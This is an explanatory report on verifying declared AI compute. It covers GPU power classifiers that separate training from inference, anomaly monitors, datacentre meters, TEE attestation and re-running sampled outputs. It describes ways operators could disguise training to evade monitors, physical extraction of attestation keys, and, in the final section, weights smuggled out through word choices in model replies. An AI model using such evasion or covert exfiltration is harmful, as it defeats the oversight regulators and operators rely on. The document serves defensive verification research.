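A random forest, the type of classifier Rahman and Tajdari used for telemetry, first separated AI from other work, then distinguished training from inference. It classified 97% of recordings correctly when tested on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training", the most common class, would have been right 55% of the time.

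The weight update at the end of a training step was the clearest sign of training. The forward and backward passes keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy, but memory speed limits the update. During the update, the current briefly fluctuates less and at lower frequencies. Inference lacks this dip because it has no weight update.

Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways, which cut training speed by 28% to 69% on the models they report. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a test for the dip raised detection under the fourth disguise to at least 98%.

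The inference in this study resembled prefill, with no token-by-token decode. Prefill is harder than decode to distinguish from training, which makes the result more impressive in one way, but a real service runs both phases.

The probe took about 10 million readings a second, which comes to 1.7 terabytes a day for a single GPU at two bytes per reading. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, which reduces the daily total to under 7 gigabytes. An auditor could reduce it much further by analysing the readings on site and keeping only the results.

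### Flagging whatever the operator did not declare

A classifier that works on one set of recordings can fail on another. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their data and applied it to new recordings from the same type of GPU. The version that had learned from disguised training labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training. (The rebuilt classifier was somewhat less accurate than the original even on the original data, at 91%.)

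In Kimpson's own method, the monitor learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so the verifier does not have to guess how an operator might disguise training. The idea comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200, using a small model with 168 million weights. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, and Kimpson trained an isolation forest on recordings of these three. An isolation forest divides the data repeatedly at random, and scores a recording as more unusual the fewer divisions it takes to separate it from the rest. Kimpson used separate recordings of decode and idling to set the threshold so that 5% of their five-second windows scored above it. The monitor checked a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five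 consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

On the test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The median delay was 3 seconds. Kimpson counted 47 of the episodes as detected because an alarm was already on when they began.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate during inference, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. Kimpson tested less than half an hour of decode and saw no false alarms, so the true rate during decode could be as high as 6.3 an hour, at 95% confidence. The test day included no declared prefill.

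An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, and it also reacted to training runs that discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

This broader test could suit the remote-access rule's exemption for recommender systems, which requires that the chips do nothing else. An auditor could record the recommender's power draw and have the monitor flag anything different. Kimpson did not test whether the monitor can distinguish one inference service from another. But when the monitor had not learned prefill, it flagged all prefill activity, so two kinds of inference can differ enough for the monitor to tell them apart.

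### Errors in the reference recording

The method depends on the reference, which consists of the recordings the monitor learns from and those that set the threshold. The verifier has to make them on the operator's chips. Kimpson introduced several errors and found that some cause constant alarms while others silence the monitor:

| Error in the reference | Effect | How an auditor could notice |
|---|---|---|
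| A declared workload is missing from both sets of recordings | Constant alarms when the GPU does that work | The alarms themselves |
| A declared workload is missing from the recordings the monitor learns from, but helps to set the threshold | The monitor misses hidden training and stays quiet during declared work | Run some known training, which should set off an alarm |
| The operator trained a model during the threshold recordings | The monitor can miss well-hidden training | Known training may still set off an alarm, so the test has to resemble hidden training |
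| The operator trained a model during the recordings the monitor learns from | The monitor accepts similar training as declared work | Run known training of the same kind |

The second error could easily be an honest mistake. A monitor trained only on decode gives an idle GPU a high score because idling looks very different from decode. If the recordings used to set the threshold include idling, the threshold has to rise until most of those idle windows pass. In Kimpson's test it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, above the scores of the hidden training, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

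Testing the monitor on known training would have exposed this mistake, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of the training windows, while the correct one flagged all of them. But the test can miss a smaller error. When Kimpson added a little training to the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but missed all of the best-hidden training. Passing the test therefore proves only that the monitor can detect training similar to that used in the test.

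Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days. In a rough check, a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of decode on other days. The verifier should also test the monitor on fresh recordings of every declared workload.

Witnessing the recordings is difficult because the verifier must know that the GPU is doing only the declared work, which is what the monitor is meant to establish. Kimpson compares this to inspecting nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template came from a real warhead. Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware instead. This keeps the operator from interfering, but the recordings then have to match chips in another building.

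Each new workload also needs a recording. Kimpson tested one model, but a cloud provider may serve dozens and replace them often. Nobody has measured how that would change the cost or accuracy.

### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one GPU, but across 10,000 GPUs that rate produces about 1,100 false alarms an hour. If each took one person two hours to investigate, about 2,300 people would have to be working at any moment. The alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm from an idle GPU. For GPUs busy with decode, Kimpson's data are consistent with anything from zero to 63,000 false alarms an hour.

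An auditor could combine alarms, since a large training run uses many GPUs at once. Suppose each server has eight GPUs, and the auditor investigates only if at least four of them raise an alarm in the same minute. At the study's rate, the chance that a particular GPU raises a false alarm in a particular minute is about 0.0019. There are 70 ways to choose four GPUs from eight, so the chance for the server is about

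70 × 0.0019⁴ ≈ 1 in a billion.

The 1,250 servers have 1.8 million server-minutes a day between them, so the auditor would expect less than one false alarm a year.

This calculation assumes that false alarms on different GPUs are unrelated, which may well be wrong, because a software update or a sudden change in traffic could affect every GPU in the hall at once. Kimpson did not test several GPUs at once, so an operator and auditor would have to measure how often alarms coincide during ordinary work. The rule would also miss training that used three or fewer GPUs in each server.

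### Getting a probe onto the cable

Both studies used an H200 NVL, a card that plugs into a server and has its own power cable. Many data centre GPUs are modules mounted on a circuit board, so they have no such cable to clip a probe around. Even on the H200 NVL, the probe misses the current that the card draws through its slot.

Neither study used a model spread across several GPUs, as the largest models are. Gargiulo and Kulp expect an auditor would need access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might require one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

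A sensor precise enough to recognise training might also reveal the operator's trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and weights. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator and the verifier agree on a simple, open design and inspect the devices. The operator would physically limit how much data a sensor can send out, and the verifier would seal it in a case that shows any tampering. The two sides would then need less trust in each other, but someone would still have to build and inspect all the sensors.

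### Could a rack or building meter do the job?

Large training runs cause regular swings in power that a meter further from the chip might detect. About once a second, the GPUs compute together, then pause to exchange results. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, report that power falls by an average of 30% during each exchange, and note that grid monitoring reports have linked AI data centres to oscillations of about this frequency. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GPUs, where these swings add up across the whole data centre. Inference services usually don't produce such synchronised swings.

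In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated power data to test whether a meter could detect this rhythm. The rhythm is hard to detect because it speeds up and slows down as GPUs overheat or network links become congested. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated training with a steady rhythm, but only 23% once the rhythm drifted substantially.

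Their method follows the rhythm as it changes. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second slices, and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for a path through the slices that stays on a strong frequency without jumping around. The score is

(total strength along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of slices,

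where strength is the logarithm of the power at the chosen frequency divided by the median power across the range. Random fluctuations from inference score poorly because no single slow-moving path stays strong. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of inference recordings.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, each reading includes both the high and low parts of a typical cycle, and the rhythm largely disappears; detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging. Existing instruments may well fail this requirement. The rack power supplies at the Meta site average over one second, and the operator logs their readings only every few seconds, so a verifier would need its own meter even if it trusted Meta completely.

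Metering power at the panels would require far fewer devices than using current probes. According to Ardestani and colleagues, a power panel at the site they describe can supply up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for about four racks of 36 GPUs. Covering 10,000 GPUs would therefore require at least 70 panel meters.

A 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about three false alarms a day from each meter, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive five-minute recordings. For each recording, they calculated p, the share of known inference recordings that scored at least as high, and converted it into a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p). They multiplied the factors and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A typical inference recording has a p of 0.5, which gives a factor of 0.7 and lowers the product. A recording that scored higher than all 5,000 known inference recordings has a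 factor of about 35, so two such recordings are enough to raise an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days of inference, the method raised three false alarms. The best disguise they found escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs, but in small-scale tests it required 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

These results are promising, but they come from a simulation. Ko and Zhu based the training part on published measurements, though they had no public data from the newest data centres to check it against. Kimpson and colleagues created the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They warn that servers dedicated to prefill, or a large batch of offline inference, could draw power in a rhythm similar to training. The method would not detect training that doesn't synchronise its GPUs.

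Operators may also remove the power pulses from training for reasons unrelated to audits, because large swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. Meta's engineers developed software that evens out the GPUs' power use. Ardestani and colleagues report that it eliminated the pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that turns sudden swings into gradual changes.

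If equipment such as a battery hides the rhythm, the verifier can move its meter between that equipment and the chips. This would not help against Meta's software, which changes the power use of the GPUs themselves. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a similar effect and still detected every run. A test with a fast meter in a real data centre is needed to find out whether Meta's software leaves enough of the rhythm to detect.

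### Estimating hidden work from total energy

A meter that measures total power could also show whether a GPU used more energy than its declared work requires. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia A100s, an older type of GPU, and found that total energy is a weak check on its own because the energy per operation varies. For 16-bit arithmetic, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers in the calculation.

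Suppose an operator declares work that uses 42% of an A100's peak 16-bit speed, or 131 trillion operations a second. This could honestly require anything from 144 to 287 watts, a difference of 143 watts. The GPU's background power use is uncertain by another 41 watts. Hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so the combined 184 watts could pay for about 360 trillion of them a second. That is 1.16 times the GPU's entire 16-bit capacity. (It is possible because 8-bit operations run twice as fast and could use the remaining 58% of the time.)

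Real programs may never reach this worst case. In an experiment, though, a run with hidden work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity used the same energy as an honest run. The worst case falls to 5.9% only if the verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, which no available method can reliably establish from outside. The verifier would also have to assume that the hidden work resembled one of two examples in the study and that the GPU had not started cold. If 5.9% held for a hall of 10,000 GPUs, the hidden work could still equal the full output of 590 of them.

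Power use is also of limited help in finding undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. The electricity company would notice a customer that large, but could not tell from the amount alone that the building contained AI chips. Its records could still help an auditor decide which buildings to examine by satellite or in person, unless the owner generated the electricity on site.

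## Use attestation to check what software was loaded

A power meter can reveal that a GPU is doing undeclared work, but not which program it is running. To identify the program, an auditor can use attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about its identity and the software it has loaded. The identity check that helps an auditor count GPUs does not cover software beyond the firmware. For attestation to cover a tenant's programs, they must run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Running programs in a TEE is called confidential computing.

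Most customers want attestation for privacy. A hospital, for example, can run a model over patient records on a rented server without showing the records to the cloud company. An auditor can use the same signed evidence to find out what software a server ran without seeing the data.

Cryptography can also hide data during a computation without a TEE, but it is far too slow for language models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) puts the time at hundreds of seconds per token.

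### A confidential inference session

Nvidia's GPUs cannot provide this protection by themselves. As Gu and colleagues explain, they need a main processor that can run a protected virtual machine, using a technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Suppose the hospital rents a server with both:

1. The virtual machine starts. The processor computes a hash of the machine's initial memory, called a measurement, and encrypts that memory with a key the operator never receives.
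2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It checks the signatures on its firmware and agrees on a secret with the driver inside the virtual machine. From this secret the two derive the keys that protect their traffic (44 of them on the H100 that Gu and colleagues examined). A firewall in the GPU blocks the operator from most of its control registers and from the memory that holds the job.
3. The verifier, here the hospital, sends a random number, as in the GPU identity check, and the processor signs the measurement together with it.
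4. The GPU adds its own signed report on its firmware and configuration.
5. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the hashes with the values it expects. It must also make sure that the two reports belong to the same session, since two genuine reports could come from unrelated machines.
6. The verifier releases the keys. The owner of the model can hold back the key that decrypts the weights until the checks succeed, so a machine with the wrong software never gets a usable copy.
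7. The hospital sends an encrypted prompt. The virtual machine decrypts it and encrypts it again for the GPU, which decrypts it inside its protected memory, runs the model and sends the reply back the same way.

The operator's equipment carries the data at every stage, but only in encrypted form. The GPU computes on unencrypted data in its own memory, so protection there depends on the firewall and on how hard it is to get inside the chip.

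Step 5 can succeed even if the software is insecure. Gu and colleagues list flaws that researchers have found in both AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines. Breaking into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. The manufacturers fix these flaws with updates, so an auditor should insist on firmware that is recent as well as genuine.

### Four claims that attestation can support

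"The server passed attestation" can mean several things, and an auditor should ask which of these claims the evidence supports:

| Claim | Evidence | Covered by default? |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | Certificates for the processor's and GPU's keys | Yes |
| The firmware is approved | Signed hashes that match the chip makers' reference values | Yes |
| The server loaded a known software image | A signed hash of the virtual machine's initial memory | Partly; the verifier has to know which software the hash belongs to, and later changes need extra measurements |
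| A named model answered a given request | A hash of the weights, and a signature on each input and output | No |

The standard measurement describes the virtual machine only at startup, so a tenant could start with an approved image and load another program later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes two ways to deal with this.

One option is to keep measuring software after startup. A component of the Linux operating system can hash files as programs open them, record each file's name and hash in a log, and add the hash to a register that allows additions but not changes. The verifier compares the log with the register, then accepts or rejects the files by name and hash.

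The other approach is to restrict which programs can start. Operators often package a program and the files it needs as a container. The virtual machine can hold a policy that lists the permitted containers, and the attestation report can include the policy's hash. A verifier then checks that the virtual machine contains the software that enforces the policy, that the policy is the expected one, and that the policy permits only the expected container.

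Both methods produce hashes, and a hash is useful only if the auditor knows which software it identifies. If the software is open source and always compiles to an identical file, the auditor can compile it and compute the hash. If the operator publishes only the compiled program, the auditor can hash that. But if the program is secret, the auditor has to accept the developer's word about which program the hash identifies. The auditor could confirm that the same program ran every day for a year without knowing whether it served customers or trained models.

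Imamura, who works at the confidential-computing company Acompany, proposes a way for an auditor to check software without seeing its code. One TEE compiles the source code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program. A second TEE runs automated tests on the same source and signs the results. The auditor matches the two statements by the source hash. In principle, the tests could look for code that updates a model's weights, but Imamura's prototype only ran a standard security scanner on a Python program. A developer could run many tests and show only the favourable results, so the auditor should choose the tests in advance.

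### Prove which model gave an answer

Knowing which software image was loaded is not enough to identify the model, because serving software usually loads the weights from separate files. The same image could run a small model in the morning and a large one in the afternoon.

*KNOX* (2026), a design for regulating AI systems with TEEs, adds a certificate that a particular set of weights produced a particular output from a particular input on attested hardware. The software in the TEE hashes the weights once per run. For each request, it hashes the input and output, then signs all three hashes together with the GPU's attestation.

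Hashing the weights once, when a server starts, is a sensible compromise. At, say, 2 GB a second, 70 GB of weights take 35 seconds to hash, which is acceptable at startup but too slow before every reply. After the weights are hashed, the TEE has to prevent anyone from changing them in memory. The certificates need little storage, since a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature for each of 100 million daily requests come to about 10 GB a day.

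The auditor has to trust the serving software to hash the same weights that it uses, so the certificate is only as reliable as the evidence about the software image. The auditor also needs a reference hash from the model's developer. Changing a single weight or storing the model at lower precision changes the hash, so the developer would have to register a hash for every version it deploys. An auditor who isn't allowed to read customers' text needs the certificate to list the hash of the weights separately, because a single hash of the weights, prompt and reply can't be checked without the text.

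A valid certificate also proves nothing about outputs without one. If an operator presents certificates for 60% of the tokens its chips could have produced, the other 40% of capacity may have sat idle or run something else.

An ordinary signature from an API vendor is much weaker evidence than attestation. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing API responses, acknowledges that its signatures do not prove which weights or hardware produced a reply. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. With attestation, the customer instead trusts the chip maker's keys and firmware.

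Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back. Ansari does not count this as a certificate for the whole answer, and found that none of AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google offered one in September 2026. He expects per-output certificates to take roughly five to ten years. That may be too pessimistic, since *KNOX* builds on hardware that operators can already buy, and most of the remaining work appears to be engineering and persuading vendors to offer the certificates. Until they do, an auditor who wants to check which model gave an answer will usually have to re-run the request.

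### Could attestation prove exclusive use?

The US remote-access rule exempts chips that run only a recommender system, and attestation could provide better evidence that a chip qualifies than a power reading or a bill. The operator would use a container policy that permits only the recommender, and the software would hash the weights so that nobody could substitute a chatbot.

The retailer could still shut down the approved virtual machine at night and start another, so the auditor has to repeat the challenge at unpredictable times. Suppose the retailer uses 300 of its 1,000 H100s for a chatbot for six hours every night, and the auditor challenges 20 randomly chosen chips once a day at a random time. The challenge has a 25% chance of falling within those six hours. If it does, the chance that at least one of the 20 chips is running the chatbot is 1 − 0.7^20, or more than 99.9%. Over ten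 days, the auditor has about a 94% chance of catching the retailer.

The auditor should require a reply within seconds, so that the retailer doesn't have time to restart the approved software. A missing reply has to count as a failure that needs an explanation, because confidential computing does not stop an operator from switching a machine off. Some failures will have innocent causes, such as a server being down for repair.

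### The protection also hides work from the provider

The threat model for confidential computing includes the operator as a possible attacker. This helps a tenant prove to an outsider what work it ran, but it removes much of the evidence an operator uses to check its tenants.

Gu and colleagues measured part of the loss by trying to read all 4.2 million register positions through which a host computer can control an H100. About 333,000 returned a non-zero value in normal mode, compared with only 1,042 in confidential mode.

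Nvidia also disables kernel profiling in confidential mode, because detailed measurements of a program could reveal the data it is processing. An operator therefore can't use the *Wave* project's method of estimating the size of a tenant's model from profiling counters.

The operator can still see:

- the customer's account, the chips it rents, how they connect to each other and how many hours it uses them, all of which Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists among the records that providers already collect
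- the amount and timing of network traffic, though not its contents if the tenant encrypts it
- power use, which a meter outside the chip can measure as before
- some traces of the traffic between the processor and the GPU. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that a host could follow the status of commands and might be able to estimate the size of some transfers from their timing.

An operator should not build its monitoring on those traces, because Gu and colleagues reported them to Nvidia as security weaknesses and recommended ways to remove them.

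Power readings may also need new reference recordings, because confidential mode can change how a GPU behaves. In one test of poorly configured software, average power fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU spent more time waiting. A classifier trained on ordinary inference might not recognise the new pattern.

If a provider offers confidential computing to everyone, a tenant with something to hide can use it to keep data from the provider, just as a hospital can. Banning it would expose every legitimate customer's data. It would be better to offer the protection on condition that large tenants share their attestation reports. The provider would then learn which software image each of these tenants had loaded, but not the data it processed. A tenant whose software is secret would also have to provide evidence of what the image does.

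The tenant could also run an approved monitor inside the TEE. If the monitor is part of the attested image, it could in principle provide the safeguards against false readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs, and send the provider only a verdict, such as "inference". The tenant must not be able to change the monitor after the machine starts. Somebody would also have to test whether the classifier still works in confidential mode. *KNOX* applies a related idea to AI agents. It produces signed evidence that the system checked a tool call against every applicable rule, and that the tool ran only if the call passed.

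### What it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing that confidential computing has little performance overhead. But their method is good. They ran each job with and without protection on the same eight-B200 server, with the same disks and model.

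| Job | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Inference with a 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference with the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, with the serving software as shipped | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, with 16-bit numbers | 10% to 13% |

Arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost the same speed in both modes. The extra time comes from encrypting commands and data as they travel between chips.

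Each command that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 commands for each decode step, which added roughly 2,220 microseconds to a step that normally took 4,510. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Software that groups the commands together avoids most of this delay. The GPU also loses a lot of time waiting for the processor to collect each new token, but a software patch can remove that delay. The 30% to 40% slowdowns therefore come mostly from poor configuration.

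The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. Encryption reduced the speed of data exchanges among groups of GPUs by about 10%. It slows training more than inference because GPUs that train a model together exchange more data.

The penalty also depends on the length of the replies. On eight GPUs with prompts of 1,024 tokens, it was 14% for replies of 256 tokens but about 1% for replies of 2,048. Prefill involves heavy traffic between the GPUs, and a longer reply spreads that overhead over more tokens. The penalty is likely to exceed the headline figure for a service that reads long documents and gives one-line answers.

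For a hall of 10,000 GPUs, a 3% performance penalty is equivalent to losing 300 GPUs, and a 35% penalty to losing 3,500. An operator that rejects attestation because the penalty seems too large may be relying on measurements from software that nobody has tuned for attestation.

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, academic researchers Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a performance loss of 4% to 8% on H100s, which shrank as they processed more requests together or used longer prompts. These losses are somewhat higher than Asad and Grunseid's best results, but they support the pair's conclusion that the loss can be modest.

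Neither result establishes the overhead for the largest services. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting a protected virtual machine takes. They also tested only one server, so their figures exclude the transfer of the KV cache between separate prefill and decode servers. Confidential mode on their system blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network, so this transfer has to take a slower path. Asad and Grunseid expect new hardware standards to remove the restriction, but for now the overhead for a service with separate prefill and decode servers could be well above 3%.

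### Why physical access matters

Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys and passed GPU attestation. Intel treats these physical attacks as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to work from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, so customers cannot assume that its protections will stop them.

Anyone who obtains a valid attestation key may be able to sign a false report that passes the usual checks. How much this matters depends on who is being audited. A tenant that rents a server can't normally touch the hardware, so the data centre's operator can still rely on attestation to audit the tenant. The data centre's owner can examine its own servers for as long as it likes without outsiders knowing, so attestation without physical safeguards is weak evidence for a regulator auditing that owner.

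The regulator could add tamper-evident seals, cameras and surprise inspections. It could also keep its own list of the keys in each building, reject reports signed with any others, and look for keys whose certificates add up to more work than one chip could do. By the earlier estimate, one H100 running a 70-billion-weight model can produce at most about 7,000 tokens a second. If one H100's certificates for that model add up to 70,000 tokens a second, either the certificates are false or someone is using its key for other machines.

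Apple has adopted some similar measures for servers in buildings it does not own. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) service runs AI requests from Apple devices when they need a larger model than the device can hold. In June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, and it can add entries but not change existing ones.

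For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. Compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not be enough to break the chain (InfoQ, 2026). This is a strong defence against a leaked key or a dishonest supplier, but a less complete one against the building's owner, who has physical access to both vendors' chips.

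### Where attested inference is available

Duddu and He note that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS all offer TEEs, so a tenant can rent suitable hardware, install its own model and give an auditor the attestation reports. However, Ansari found in September 2026 that neither Google's nor AWS's model API let customers verify that inference took place in a TEE, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document confidential inference at all. Ansari attributes this to the vendors' product decisions, since the technology exists, and estimates that they could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years.

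In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which pairs its own accelerators with AMD processors. According to IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026), the companies describe it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. But TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* found that important security details remained unpublished, and that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines. An auditor should ask Google for a sample attestation report before assuming that the 8tx can support an audit.

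PCC has gone further than these services in publishing its software. When Apple launched it in 2024, the company promised to release the software image of every production build and list it in a public log that nobody can secretly alter (quoted in Willison, 2024). A user's device sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software in the log. Apple therefore cannot give one user a different version without listing it publicly or defeating the check. Researchers can study the software in a test environment that Apple describes in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, and an outside auditor examines the company's controls over how it sets up the servers.

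The original version runs on Apple's own chips, which is a problem for an outside auditor. The security company Trail of Bits warned in its review, *PCC* (2024), that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. The Google Cloud version is better in this respect because some of the evidence comes from other companies' hardware. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Apple and Google also built an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect it.

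In June, Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, publish all the software for the Google Cloud version, and release an updated security guide later in the year. An auditor should therefore look for a matching entry in the public log before relying on a report from one of these servers.

Apple designed the log to protect users' privacy. An auditor can use it to establish which software was allowed to process a request, but it does not record how many requests a data centre handled, which customers sent them or how many chips were used. The auditor would need the operator's usage records for that information. Apple also built PCC so that even its own staff cannot look inside a running server.

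## Re-run a sample of the outputs

An auditor can also check an output by running the same model on the same prompt and comparing the answers. This does not depend on keys that a chip maker installed, and it can work for model APIs that offer no certificates. The auditor can do it days later, for a small share of the requests:

1. For every request, the operator records the prompt, the model version, the settings and the reply, and sends the verifier a hash of the record. After that, the operator can't change the record unnoticed.
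2. The verifier picks some of the records at random.
3. The operator hands over those records, and the verifier checks them against the hashes.
4. The verifier runs the declared model on hardware it trusts and compares the results with the recorded replies.

The idea is older than language models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that volunteer computing projects reduced errors by giving participants some tasks with known answers.

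Checking a reply takes less GPU time than writing it. The verifier already has the whole reply, so it can feed the prompt and reply to the model together, as in prefill, and get the model's prediction for every position at once. On the earlier figures for a model with 70 billion weights, an H100 serving one user needs about 10.5 seconds to write a 500-token reply, but only about 0.2 seconds to process that reply and a 1,000-token prompt. Batching makes decode more efficient, so the saving is smaller in practice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode.

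### Why two honest runs can differ

Rounding complicates the comparison in step 4. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

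A GPU divides long sums among many parallel circuits. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and often the number of requests in the batch, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers when the service is busy. This usually doesn't change the text, but if two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and every later token may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different replies.

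Most services also add randomness on purpose. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software chooses among the high-scoring tokens partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the formula can reproduce them.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

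Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, uses the seed to remove the deliberate randomness and then measures what is left. In the sampling procedure they studied, the software chooses the token with the highest value of

logit + temperature × random noise.

The verifier calculates these values with the same seed, then subtracts the value of the token in the reply from the highest value to find the gap. Suppose the assistant from the earlier example is recommending somewhere to stay in Lisbon, and the verifier's values are 5.3 for "hotel", 5.1 for "hostel" and 1.2 for "castle". The gap is zero for "hotel" and 0.2 for "hostel", which rounding could explain, but 4.1 for "castle". The verifier calculates the values for each token from the operator's preceding tokens, so one early difference does not invalidate the later comparisons.

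More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the operator was honest. But a faulty set-up often matches on more than 95%, so the verifier has to average the gaps over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues measure how well this average separates honest from faulty set-ups using the area under a curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of faulty batches the test catches against the share of honest batches it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The full area equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Karvonen and colleagues used a stricter version that counts only thresholds at which the test wrongly flags fewer than 1% of honest batches.

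An operator can save memory and money by storing each model weight in 4 bits instead of 16, but customers then get a slightly different model. Token-DiFR detected this 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Compressing the KV cache to 8 bits is a smaller change, and usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, on A100 and H200 GPUs. For the largest model, the verifier had trouble telling a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest examples came from a mix of GPU types. Matching the operator's hardware and software solved this. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

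Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the operator, but the operator has to disclose the seed and its sampling procedure. Without them, an auditor can set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness. This is a good way to find honest mistakes, but a dishonest operator could run the proper model only for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all others.

Another version, Activation-DiFR, compares short fingerprints of the model's internal values. It needs no shared seed and detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. But a match shows only that the model can produce those fingerprints when it processes the text. An operator could get the text from elsewhere and then run the model over it.

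### Data hidden in the replies

An attacker who controls an inference server could smuggle out a model's weights by encoding them in the choice of words in its replies. The replies would look normal because several words are plausible at most points. A shared seed removes most of that freedom because it makes one token the expected choice at each point.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of check to limit how much data an attacker could hide. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the detector cut the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, the estimated time to steal a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic rises from about one day to more than 200. A terabyte a day is 500 million replies, at 2 GB per million, so theft from a smaller service would take longer.

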